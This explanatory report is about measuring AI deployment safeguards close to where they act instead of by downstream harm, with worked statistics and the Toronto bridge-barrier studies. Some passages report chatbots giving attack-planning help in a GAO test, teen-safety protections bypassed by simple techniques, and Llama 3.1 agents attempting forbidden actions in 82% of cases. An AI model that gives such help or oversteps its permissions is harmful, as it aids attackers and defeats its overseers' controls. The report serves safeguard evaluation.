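# Evaluating AI safeguards close to where they act instead of by downstream harm

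## What a deployment safeguard is and what its evaluation should show

A deployment safeguard is a measure a company takes to stop or limit harm from an AI system in use. Most of these systems are assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which answer questions, write text and produce images for hundreds of millions of people. A small share of those people want help with fraud, violence or abuse. Others turn to an assistant during a mental-health crisis, when a careless answer could make things worse. Companies respond by training the assistant to refuse some requests, screening what it writes, closing accounts, and directing people in distress to a helpline.

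Safeguards are nearly always only partly effective, so an evaluation should show how much harm a safeguard prevents. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, wrote in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards in place. Prevented harm is hard to observe, because fraud and violence happen outside the system and depend on many people whom the company never meets. Evaluators often measure something closer to the safeguard instead, such as how often the assistant still gives harmful help. Whether this is a sound substitute is disputed.

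### The main kinds of safeguard

Refusal training acts on the model itself, teaching it to decline harmful requests, such as one for code to break into a company's network. The AI developer Magic promised in its safety policy to train models to "robustly refuse requests for aid in causing harm" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes such training under model development because it takes place before release. But it takes effect when people use the model, so an evaluator can treat it like any other deployment safeguard.

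Filters are separate programs that read the user's request before the assistant does, or the assistant's answer before the user does. An output filter might block a fake bank warning that asks the reader for a password. Bengio and colleagues judge filters very effective at reducing misuse and accidental harm, though they need extra computing power and some attacks defeat them.

Account checks and bans deal with the person making the request. Nield's *I Analyzed the Seven Biggest AI Chatbots* describes how ChatGPT estimates a user's age from signals such as the time of day and the topics of conversation. Users under 18 get ChatGPT for Teens, which has additional protections. In a ban, the company closes a user's account, for example because the user keeps asking for fraudulent messages.

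A rate limit caps the number of requests one account can send in a given period. Fifty requests an hour would be plenty for a student writing an essay but far too few for someone trying to produce ten thousand personalised scam messages in a day.

Crisis responses are for users who may harm themselves. When someone writes about suicide, the assistant gives a helpline number, and on some teenagers' accounts the company may also alert a parent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have protocols that end the dialogue and redirect the user to crisis resources, according to *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025). The same paper cites studies in which models reliably refused explicit requests for suicide methods but handled ambiguous distress inconsistently.

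Limits on image editing stop a tool from making certain pictures, such as ones that undress the person in an uploaded photograph. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued over sexualised images of children that Grok had created, the kind of harm these limits are meant to prevent.

Companies usually combine several of these measures, a practice known as defence in depth. If refusal training fails on a request, an output filter may still catch the answer. But combining safeguards makes evaluation harder, because evaluators can easily credit two of them with the same blocked answer.

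### Did it operate, did it change anything, did it reduce harm?

An evaluation may show that a safeguard operated, that it changed what users received, or that it reduced harm in the world. People often treat these as the same finding, although each needs its own evidence.

The most basic question about a safeguard is whether it operated, such as whether a filter fired, an account closed or an alert went out. In October 2026 ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported a finding by the watchdog group Common Sense Media that several protections for children failed to work as intended. According to ACCESS Newswire's *Safe on Social* (2026), a press release critical of OpenAI, the group's testers used more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent and talked about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent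 received an alert. The press release also includes OpenAI's reply that alerts take about three hours to switch on and that much of the testing came before the parental controls were fully active. If OpenAI is right, the test shows what happens in the first hours of a new account and is weaker evidence about established ones. Either way, the dispute is about whether the safeguards operated, and it leaves open what an alert would have done for a child.

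A safeguard can operate constantly and change very little. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, points out that a monitor adds nothing when it catches a request the model would have refused anyway. A company that counts these catches as successes will overrate its monitor. An evaluator has to look at what reached users to learn what changed for them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's test of ChatGPT, reported by Newsroom America, measured what users receive. Researchers posing as children received harmful responses 41% of the time, and 82% of the time when they used simple techniques to get around the safeguards. These figures don't show how much the safeguards changed the responses, because that would require comparing them with results for the same requests with the safeguards off.

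Harm in the world is even further removed from the safeguard. A fraudster may receive a scam message and send it to people who all delete it, or he may be refused and write the message himself. Safeguards can also cause harm. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* argues that an abrupt refusal may hurt a person who is already in severe distress. The argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens, but there is a real possibility that a crisis response activates, changes what the user receives, and leaves the user worse off.

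A covert GAO test, published in November 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence*, had a different result at each stage. In spring 2026, GAO investigators tried to get attack-planning information from Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Safeguards operated on all four platforms. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) lists refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. The investigators still got usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, but the test gives no direct evidence about harm because, as GAO noted, the success of an actual attack would depend on circumstances beyond the information the platforms supplied.

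IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. That safeguard operated too late to change what the tester had received. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors, working from outside the companies, could not tell whether a safeguard had operated or an error had occurred.

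GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test captured a single point in time and involved too few trials for statistical significance. OpenAI later reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. GAO's report did not independently verify that result.

The same distinctions apply to every kind of safeguard, though the evidence looks different in each case.

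| Safeguard | Sign that it operated | Change in what users receive | Harm it should reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines a request | Fewer answers with usable harmful help | Crimes that such help makes easier |
| Output filter | The filter blocks an answer | Fewer usable scam messages | Money that victims lose |
| Account ban | The company closes an account | Less harmful help for that person, on any account | Crimes by that person |
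| Rate limit | An account reaches its cap | Fewer harmful messages per person per day | Losses from mass mailings |
| Crisis response | A helpline number appears | More people in crisis get a clear referral | Self-harm and suicide |
| Image-editing limit | The tool declines an edit | Fewer sexualised images of real people | Abuse and blackmail of those people |

### The basic terms, with a scam filter as the example

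In an invented example, an assistant gives usable scam text, meaning text a fraudster could send with little or no change, in 2 of every 1,000 conversations. The company adds an output filter, and the rate falls to 1 in 1,000. Over a million conversations, that is 1,000 conversations with usable scam text instead of 2,000.

The point of action is the event that the safeguard changes directly, which here is whether the scam text reaches the user. Evaluators take a proximal measure at or just after this point, before other people's choices have much influence. One such measure is the rate of conversations with usable scam text. The number of answers the filter blocks is also proximal, but it is a poor guide to success because it can rise when the filter improves, when more fraudsters arrive, or when the filter starts to block innocent messages.

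The downstream outcome is the harm that ultimately matters, here the money victims lose. Before the text can lead to that loss, a fraudster has to send it, a recipient has to believe it, and a bank has to let the payment through.

A baseline is what happens under the same conditions without the safeguard. For the filter it is 2 in 1,000, provided that the users, their requests and the underlying model are the same with and without the filter. The right baseline depends on the question. In its response to GAO, Anthropic questioned whether the test showed any advantage of AI over ordinary internet searches. Answering that requires a comparison with a person who has a search engine and no assistant, whereas evaluating the filter requires a comparison with the same assistant when the filter is off. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any speed advantage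 was outside the scope of its investigation.

A confounder is something that affects the outcome and also differs between the situations with and without the safeguard, so that an evaluator mistakes its effect for the safeguard's. Suppose that the company released a new version of the model on the day it switched on the filter, and that the new version would have brought the rate down to 1.6 in 1,000 by itself. A comparison of before and after still shows a fall from 2 to 1. But the fall has two parts:

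(2.0 − 1.6) + (1.6 − 1.0) = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 per 1,000 conversations

The new model accounts for 0.4 of the reduction and the filter for 0.6. Relative to its proper baseline of 1.6, the filter removes 37.5% of the scam text, less than the 50% obtained from the simple comparison.

Attribution means establishing how much of a change one safeguard caused. In this version of the example, it means arriving at 0.6 instead of 1.0. The company could do that by running the new model with and without the filter on similar conversations. Attributing a change in victims' losses would be much harder. If banks began to delay suspicious payments in the same month, losses might fall for that reason alone, and the company couldn't turn off the banks' policy to compare.

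### How much anyone knows about real-world effectiveness

The International AI Safety Report is the broadest assessment of the evidence. More than 100 experts helped prepare it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. In its November 2025 key update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, and that effectiveness varies over time and between applications. They explained that companies develop and release models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data, while attackers keep changing their methods. The field also has few shared metrics for how well safeguards perform in the real world.

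Few organisations seem to be closing that gap themselves. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on how they manage AI risks. Few of the 20 systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes. Most of the figures that exist measure what happens close to the safeguard. For example, the update reports that sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, succeeded about half the time in circumventing a model's protections with inputs designed for that purpose.

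The full report of February 2026 similarly describes the evidence on how effective safeguards are across diverse real-world uses as limited, and notes that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. This is in slight tension with its favourable verdict on filters. The two are easiest to reconcile if the verdict is mainly about what filters stop, and the doubt is mainly about what then happens outside the system.

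Bengio and colleagues find that the misuse of AI for scams is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are scarce. An evaluator who wanted to judge the scam filter starting from fraud losses would therefore not know how much fraud involves AI. Bengio and colleagues also see a problem with measurements near the system, an "evaluation gap" in which results in tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice. Their report's evidence dates from before December 2025, so it does not cover the models of 2026. GAO's later test does not reduce the main uncertainty.

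Some gaps in knowledge exist because of who holds the data. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, lists assessing safeguards as an open problem. Few studies examine how people, including offenders, use platforms, and companies may lack an incentive to give researchers access. Some measures would also require investigators to trace images across several platforms back to the model that made them, which no single company can do with its own records.

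### The dispute over where to measure

Other fields have long distinguished near outcomes from far ones. A drug trial may record blood pressure as well as strokes. A trial of a health app may record whether users walk within an hour of a prompt, as well as their health a year later. Safety engineers at a chemical plant count small leaks as well as explosions.

The argument for judging AI safeguards by downstream outcomes starts from their purpose. People want a scam filter so that there are fewer victims, and a lower rate of scam text is only a means to that end. An evaluation that measures only the filter's performance can also miss burdens that fall elsewhere. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), on AI in scientific peer review, argues that evaluators should look beyond a safeguard's ability to detect or block and also count the human work of checking its outputs, its errors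 and who bears them, and how behaviour changes once it is in place. Skilled users may adapt to a control while its mistakes continue to affect ordinary users, and a low rate of harmful answers would not reveal any of these problems.

The argument for the proximal measure is mainly that its results are easier to attribute to the safeguard. The company controls the filter, can compare similar conversations with and without it, and can see the result at once. Measuring only more distant outcomes may also hide a problem. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) examined AI agents, systems that carry out actions as well as produce text, and recorded both how often they attempted a forbidden action and how often the action took effect. In one condition, Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden actions in 82% of cases, and the actions took effect in 41% of cases. Someone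 who looked only at the effects would underestimate the danger if the guardrail failed. Using the attempts as a baseline also shows the guardrail's contribution in that experiment, a reduction of 41 percentage points.

A well-run comparison can establish that a scam filter halves the amount of usable scam text an assistant gives out. Showing that victims lose less money as a result also requires evidence about what fraudsters do when the assistant doesn't give them the text.

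## Why downstream outcomes rarely show what a safeguard did

Comparing fraud figures from before and after a company adds a scam filter to its AI assistant usually won't show whether the filter reduces victims' losses, even when it works well. Most fraud has nothing to do with the assistant, total fraud changes for many other reasons, and the figures arrive late and depend on how many victims report it.

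### Dilution

If most of the measured harm never passed through the safeguarded system, even a large effect inside the system makes little difference to the total. Let H be the number of harmful events in a month without the safeguard, s the share of them that pass through the system, and e the fraction of that share that the safeguard stops. The H(1 − s) events outside the system stay as they were. The H·s events inside it fall to H·s·(1 − e). The new total is

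H(1 − s) + H·s·(1 − e) = H(1 − s·e)

so the outcome falls by the fraction s·e.

In the invented example, suppose victims report 10,000 frauds a month and fraudsters used this assistant in 2% of them. If the filter halves those 200 frauds, s·e is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The monthly total drops by only 100, or 1%, even though the filter stopped half the frauds it could have stopped. That estimate is generous, because it assumes that no fraudster who loses the assistant's help finds another way to write the message.

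A share of about 2% is not far from the real figures for AI as a whole. Of the 1,008,597 complaints the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received in 2025, 22,364 (2.2%) referred to AI, and these accounted for about 4.3% of the money lost, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. The FBI thinks the count may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims often cannot tell who or what wrote a message. But the count covers every AI tool that fraudsters used, so one company's assistant accounts for only part of it.

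The share also depends on which outcome an evaluator picks. For investment scams, iTnews reports $632 million in confirmed AI-assisted losses out of $8.6 billion, or about 7%. Choosing a narrower outcome can therefore reduce dilution, provided that someone collects figures for it.

Companies that run experiments on their websites face this problem when they randomly assign users to an old or a new version of a page that many of them never open. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) shows how including these users dilutes the measured effect, and recommends analysing only the users whom the change could have reached. To find the effect on everyone, an analyst can estimate the effect on that group and multiply it by the group's share of the population. *Zero to Hero* (2021) describes this method as more precise than comparing everyone directly.

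Unaffected users contribute an effect of exactly zero, but *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) shows that including them can make an estimate more precise if their behaviour varies little. Fraud outside the assistant varies a great deal, so including it is unlikely to help.

The website remedy works because the company's logs record who opened the page. Fraud complaints don't normally record which assistant, if any, wrote the message, so an evaluator has only the total. If they did, the evaluator could pick out the 200 relevant frauds, and their fall to 100 would be clear within a month or two.

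### Random variation

A fall of 100 in 10,000 would still be visible if the monthly total were otherwise constant. But if the total has a standard deviation of 500, a typical month lies a few hundred cases above or below the average, and the evaluator needs enough months of data from before and after the filter's launch for this variation to average out.

The usual target is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that a real effect of the expected size has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result, while a filter with no effect has only a 5% chance of doing so. For a difference d between two averages, and a standard deviation σ, the number of months needed on each side is approximately

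n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With σ = 500 and d = 100,

n = 2 × 7.85 × 500² / 100² ≈ 392 months

or nearly 33 years before the filter and 33 years after it.

Most of that wait is due to dilution. The difference d equals H·s·e, so if the noise stays the same, the sample needed is proportional to 1/(s·e)². If fraudsters used the assistant in 1% of frauds instead of 2%, the evaluator would need four times as long, about 1,570 months on each side. If they used it in every fraud, the filter would remove 5,000 cases a month, and one month on each side would be more than enough.

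The standard deviation of 500 is invented, but the comparison would be impractical even with a lower one. If frauds were independent random events, a monthly count averaging 10,000 would have a standard deviation of about 100, the square root of 10,000, and the evaluator would still need 16 months on each side. The actual variation is likely to be greater because fraud tends to come in waves, as when one gang sends out a large batch of messages. The formula also treats each month as independent of the last, so a wave that lasts several months makes the true requirement longer.

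The same filter is easy to assess at the point where it acts. Suppose the company samples 100,000 conversations with the filter off and 100,000 with it on, and finds usable scam text in 200 of the first group and 100 of the second. Chance alone would typically move the difference between these counts by about √(200 + 100) ≈ 17.3 conversations, which is its standard error. The observed difference of 100 is about 5.8 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 million comparisons.

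For the 80% power that took 392 months a side in the fraud figures, roughly 23,500 conversations in each group would do. The filter halves its target in both cases. But every sampled conversation passes through the assistant, so s is 1, and events in the wider world add no noise. (If a few fraudsters account for many of the conversations, the standard error is somewhat larger, though an effect this size leaves plenty of room.)

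### Confounding

More data reduces random variation, but it does nothing about other causes that change at the same time as the safeguard. Suppose that fraud rises by 3%, or 300 cases a month, for reasons unconnected with the assistant. The filter still removes its 100 cases. The monthly total goes from 10,000 to

10,000 + 300 − 100 = 10,200

and a comparison of before and after suggests that the filter increased fraud by 2%. With a longer series the estimate would only settle more firmly on the wrong answer. The two problems also make each other worse, since an evaluator who waits decades to average out the noise gives other causes decades in which to change.

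A 3% rise is modest by recent standards. Complaints to the FBI's centre rose 17%, from 859,532 in 2024 to 1,008,597 in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. If safeguards had prevented all 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, the total would still have risen by almost 15%.

Confounding can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. If a company adds its filter after an unusually bad month, say one with 11,000 frauds, the next month will probably be closer to the average of 10,000 whether or not the filter works. Comparing the two months would then suggest that the filter prevented about 1,000 frauds, ten times the number it stopped. Comparing regions with and without the filter could remove some of these errors, but a company can't easily confine a filter to one region and then count the frauds committed by users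 there, whose victims may be anywhere.

### Rarity

The harms that worry people most, such as an attack with a biological weapon, are so rare that counting them provides very little information. If a country suffers a certain kind of attack once every five years on average, it has a 14% chance of going ten years without one, even if the underlying risk stays the same. Ten years without an attack after a company introduces a safeguard would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguard worked.

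Evaluators can lose much of their precision even when they measure an outcome partway between the model's answer and the harm, such as whether people can carry out a difficult task with the model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a randomised trial of laboratory work. The trial measured help from AI models, not the effect of a safeguard, and the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that would normally screen such requests.

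The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

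Four people with access to the models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times the internet-only rate.

This happened in a trial that avoided several of the usual problems. Random assignment protected the main comparison from confounding, and everyone in the model group had access to the models. But few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with the models, a difference that would have needed only about 75 people in each group to detect. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance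 of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 320 people in each group, by the formula for comparing two proportions.

Outcomes closer to the models' advice were more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that the AI models helped people get further. This analysis of the smaller steps was exploratory, and people who get further in a protocol may still not finish it, but it gave the researchers reason to suspect a modest benefit that the final outcome could neither confirm nor rule out.

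A trial of a safeguard on the same outcome would be even harder, because a filter can't remove more help than the models give, and the core sequence didn't show whether these models gave any. The participants used mid-2025 models. If later models help novices much more, withholding that help would have a larger effect, which would be easier to detect.

### Delay and the Bloor Street Viaduct

Even when a safeguard reduces harm, the reduction may take years to appear in the figures, and early figures can be misleading. The barrier on Toronto's Bloor Street Viaduct is a well-documented example from outside AI. The viaduct once had the second-highest number of suicides of any bridge in the world, after the Golden Gate Bridge. The city put up the barrier between April 2002 and June 2003, according to a summary by the University of Bristol. Researchers then evaluated it twice and came to opposite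 conclusions about whether it had reduced deaths in the city.

*Effect of a barrier at Bloor Street Viaduct on suicide rates* (Sinyor and Levitt, 2010) compared the nine years before the barrier was built, 1993 to 2001, with the four years from July 2003 to June 2007. Suicides at the viaduct fell from 9.3 a year to none, but suicides by jumping across Toronto barely changed, from 56.4 a year to 56.6. Those at other bridges rose from 8.7 to 14.2 a year, a statistically significant increase. Sinyor and Levitt concluded that the barrier had prevented suicides at the viaduct but might not reduce the total when comparable bridges are nearby.

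Seven years later, in *Did the suicide barrier work after all?*, Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues (2017) returned to the coroner's records, comparing the eleven years before the barrier (1993 to 2003) with the eleven years after (2004 to 2014). They again found almost no deaths at the viaduct once the barrier was up, but this time deaths at Toronto's other bridges were close to their earlier level, and deaths from all bridges had fallen from 18.8 to 10.0 a year. They concluded that the barrier appeared to have worked as intended.

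| Suicides per year in Toronto | 2010 study: before | 2010 study: after | 2017 study: before | 2017 study: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloor Street Viaduct | 9.3 | 0 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| Other bridges | 8.7 | 14.2 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Buildings | 38.5 | 42.7 | 38.1 | 41.2 |
| All jumping | 56.4 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 51.3 |

The length of follow-up explains much of the disagreement. The viaduct accounted for about 16% of the city's deaths by jumping, so even a perfect barrier could lower that total by only about 16%. The 2010 study compared nine years before the barrier with four years after. If yearly deaths varied only as independent random events do, the study had about a 59% chance of detecting a fall of that size, even if nobody had jumped from another place instead. Eleven years on each side raises the chance to a little over 80%.

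Low statistical power alone can't explain the significant rise in deaths at other bridges. Sinyor and colleagues found that deaths at the nearest comparable bridge rose during construction and for two years afterwards, then returned to their previous level. A study of the first four years inevitably gave that temporary rise a lot of weight.

The researchers suspect that newspapers contributed to it. Between 1998 and 2003, the main publications in Toronto ran 207 articles on suicide at the viaduct. Nearly half highlighted the barrier's cost, and about a quarter were negative about it, some suggesting that people would find another way to die. Years with more of these articles preceded years with more suicides at bridges. This part of the explanation is weaker, because the articles also preceded fewer suicides from buildings, and the researchers found no significant link with deaths by jumping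 overall. If the explanation is right, though, publicity about the barrier temporarily hid the barrier's effect.

The later study didn't settle the citywide question either. Total deaths by jumping fell from 57.0 to 51.3 a year, but the fall was not quite statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a 20% fall to a 1% rise, which includes both no change and the full 16% fall that the barrier could have achieved. The evidence for a benefit comes mainly from data on the bridges.

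The same records also contain clear evidence of confounding. After adjustment for population, suicides in Toronto by all methods fell by 36 a year, four times the average yearly number that had occurred at the viaduct. Most of this fall was in methods that a bridge barrier doesn't affect, and those deaths fell proportionally more than deaths by jumping did. Something else was changing in the city, and Sinyor and colleagues mention immigration as one possibility but acknowledge that they couldn't control for it. An evaluator who had looked only at total suicides would have credited the barrier with preventing deaths it could not have affected.

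A barrier's effect was easier to detect in Melbourne than in Toronto because it was much less diluted. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* reports that the West Gate Bridge had been the site of 41% of jumping suicides in the state of Victoria, so the barrier there produced a visible decrease in the statewide jumping suicide rate.

Both studies found nearly the same result at the viaduct itself, and the first could report it with confidence after four years. The citywide result changed with eleven years of data. Those data arrived slowly because the coroner takes more than a year to close a case, and the complete records for 2014 became available only in 2016. The barrier had been standing for 14 years when the reassessment appeared.

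Unlike a bridge barrier, an AI system doesn't stay much the same for 14 years. By the time GAO published the results of its spring 2026 test that November, OpenAI had rerun many of the requests on a newer model. Evidence about a safeguard's effect on deaths or losses may well arrive after the company has replaced both the safeguard and the model it protected.

### Changes in reporting

Most downstream figures count reported harms, so they depend on both the number of harmful events and the share that people report. Suppose that the 10,000 reported frauds in the example represent 50,000 actual frauds, of which victims report 20%. The filter reduces actual frauds by 1%, to 49,500. If an awareness campaign meanwhile persuades victims to report 21%, the official count rises to 10,395. The extra percentage point of reporting adds 495 reports, almost five times the 100 that the filter removes.

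AI incident databases are especially prone to this problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the stages between a harm and an entry in a public database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record has to exist and survive, the record has to reach a person who reports it, and the database has to pick up the report. Biases at each stage multiply. If half of the cases that reached each of the five stages passed it, about 3% of harms would enter the database. If publicity then raised the pass rate at just two stages from 50% to 60%, the number of entries would grow by 44% even if the number of harms stayed the same.

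Incident records also depend on who makes them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, relies on volunteers who submit news stories, nearly all in English. In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), one prolific submitter said they stopped looking for further reports on an incident when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. The number of reports attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it received.

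News coverage also favours certain companies and certain harms. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, found that its method favoured acute and alarming events that leave a legal trail. These databases could therefore show little about whether a safeguard against slow harm, such as a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot, succeeded or failed.

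The bias in incident reports changes over time, so it can distort the trend. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that growing public interest in AI produces more incident reports, while individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. An evaluator would have to know which effect was stronger during the months being studied. Similarly, the number of accounts a company bans for abuse partly reflects how much it has invested in finding abusers, so the number can rise because protection has improved.

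Reports of AI-related child sexual abuse material show how poorly a count can track harm. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, through which companies and the public report suspected child sexual exploitation. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. Taken at face value, these figures would mean a more than twentyfold increase from 2024 to 2025.

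But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services and contained no information that investigators could act on. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that Amazon, which filed 380,000 of about 485,000 reports in the first half of that year, was scanning its model training data for matches with known abuse images of real children. Amazon said that none of the material it reported was AI-generated. It had set its scanner to be over-inclusive, so many of the matches were false. The reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for very different reasons.

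Most of the apparent surge in AI-generated abuse images came from Amazon's scanning, a safety measure meant to keep abuse images out of its models. For months, journalists and legislators took the figures as evidence of a real surge in AI-generated material. The reports that remain without Amazon's are still serious, and include more than 7,000 in 2025 of users generating or possessing such images. Even there, the count depends on who labels the material. NCMEC staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos from the 2023 to 2025 reports as AI-generated, whereas the companies had marked just over 11,000.

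## Map the path to harm and choose where to measure

Before choosing a measure, an evaluator needs to write down what the safeguard has to achieve and map each event on the path from the AI system to the harm. The map makes it easier to see which events the safeguard can change and which depend mainly on other people.

### Write the requirement

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for companies to show that their safeguards against misuse work. The first is to state what the safeguards must achieve. The Institute, a government body that tests AI models, suggests rewriting a rule from the company's usage policy as a requirement. For example, a ban on using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The rewording matters because a company could enforce its rule against the few offenders it catches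 and still not know how many others got help from the model.

The Institute also recommends stating which offenders the safeguards must stop, along with any assumptions. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), for example, a hypothetical developer is concerned with novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It counts only attempts that a novice works on for more than two weeks. The developer considers one route to large-scale harm and sets a limit on the harm it expects by that route. An evaluator can test a claim this narrow, but not a general claim that safeguards prevent misuse.

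For the invented scam filter, the requirement might cover a person who works alone, has no technical skill, and asks the assistant for a message that impersonates a bank. The output filter must stop usable scam text from reaching that person in at least half of the conversations where they would otherwise receive it. This requirement leaves out organised gangs and romance scams, so a good result would be little evidence of the filter's value against either.

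It is worth specifying the offender even if the filter only reads text, because the type of offender probably makes a large difference further along the path. A gang, for example, can write its own messages and send far more of them. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen language models with requests written for lone amateurs, lone offenders with technical knowledge, and organised groups. The type of offender made very little difference to how much help the models gave. But the researchers fixed the requests in advance, so the test measured how models respond to the wording, not what each type of offender could achieve.

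A crisis response is meant to help a user at risk rather than stop an offender, so its requirement should describe that user, for example a teenager who hints at suicide over several messages without mentioning it directly.

After stating the requirement, the company lists its safeguards. The AI Security Institute divides safeguards into three kinds. System safeguards, such as the scam filter, keep people who are using the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as account bans, keep offenders from using it at all. Maintenance safeguards, such as a weekly update that adds newly discovered scams to the filter, keep the others effective over time. These safeguards change different events, so one measure won't suit them all. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe assesses bans separately from the filters. Otherwise the red team, the people it pays to try to defeat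 the safeguards, would keep losing their accounts and have less time to look for weaknesses.

The company then gathers evidence, such as red-team results or the model's answers to a standard set of harmful requests, and asks outsiders to collect some of it or check it. It also plans regular reassessments, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify claiming that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so.

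### Draw the path link by link

Much of the evidence that companies gather in this way concerns what the model gives to testers. How much that matters depends on what happens next. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path to harm into five stages:

- **Development:** someone creates an AI capability.
- **Diffusion:** the capability becomes available to users.
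- **Use:** someone uses it in a way that could cause harm.
- **Initial harm:** the use leads to a first harmful event.
- **Impact:** further damage follows.

In their example, a criminal uses a model to write spear-phishing emails (deceptive messages tailored to a particular target). The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into an arms manufacturer's files. The impact comes later, if the criminal sells the files to a foreign state that copies a weapon and people die as a result.

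Bernardi and colleagues suggest fixing one use, harm or impact and working out the other stages from there. They acknowledge that any real case has many more steps, and that analysts could sort these into the stages in several equally valid ways. An evaluator of the scam filter needs some of the extra steps because "use" covers both asking for a scam message and sending it, and the filter acts between the two.

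Mai and colleagues divide fraud more finely, into planning, gathering information about targets, falsification (such as impersonating a bank), engaging with the victim, evading detection, and scaling up. A filter for scam text acts mainly on falsification and engagement. The assistant might still help with planning, which a measure of scam text would not detect.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends breaking the path to harm into discrete, measurable steps and documenting how the analysts arrived at them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes tracing such a path either forward from the system or backward from the harm. Doing both is useful because an evaluator who starts from the assistant may think only of the messages it writes, while starting from a victim's empty bank account leads to the bank, the phone company and all the frauds in which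 AI played no part. The AI Security Institute is similarly mapping how offenders create, exchange and use AI-generated child abuse images, so that it can find the best points to intervene.

For each event, the evaluator should record who else acts and what could change the event even if the safeguard didn't exist. The path for the scam filter might look like this:

| Stage | Event | Who else acts | What could change it without the filter |
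|---|---|---|---|
| Development and diffusion | The public can use an assistant that writes convincing messages | Rival AI companies | A rival releases a free model |
| Use | A fraudster asks for scam text | Fraudsters | A new kind of scam becomes popular |
| Use | Usable scam text reaches the fraudster | The team that trains the model | A new version of the model refuses more requests |
| Use | The message reaches recipients | Fraudsters, email and phone companies | Spam filters improve |
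| Initial harm | A recipient believes the message and orders a payment | Recipients and their families | An awareness campaign makes people more suspicious |
| Initial harm | The payment goes through | Banks | Banks start to delay suspicious payments |
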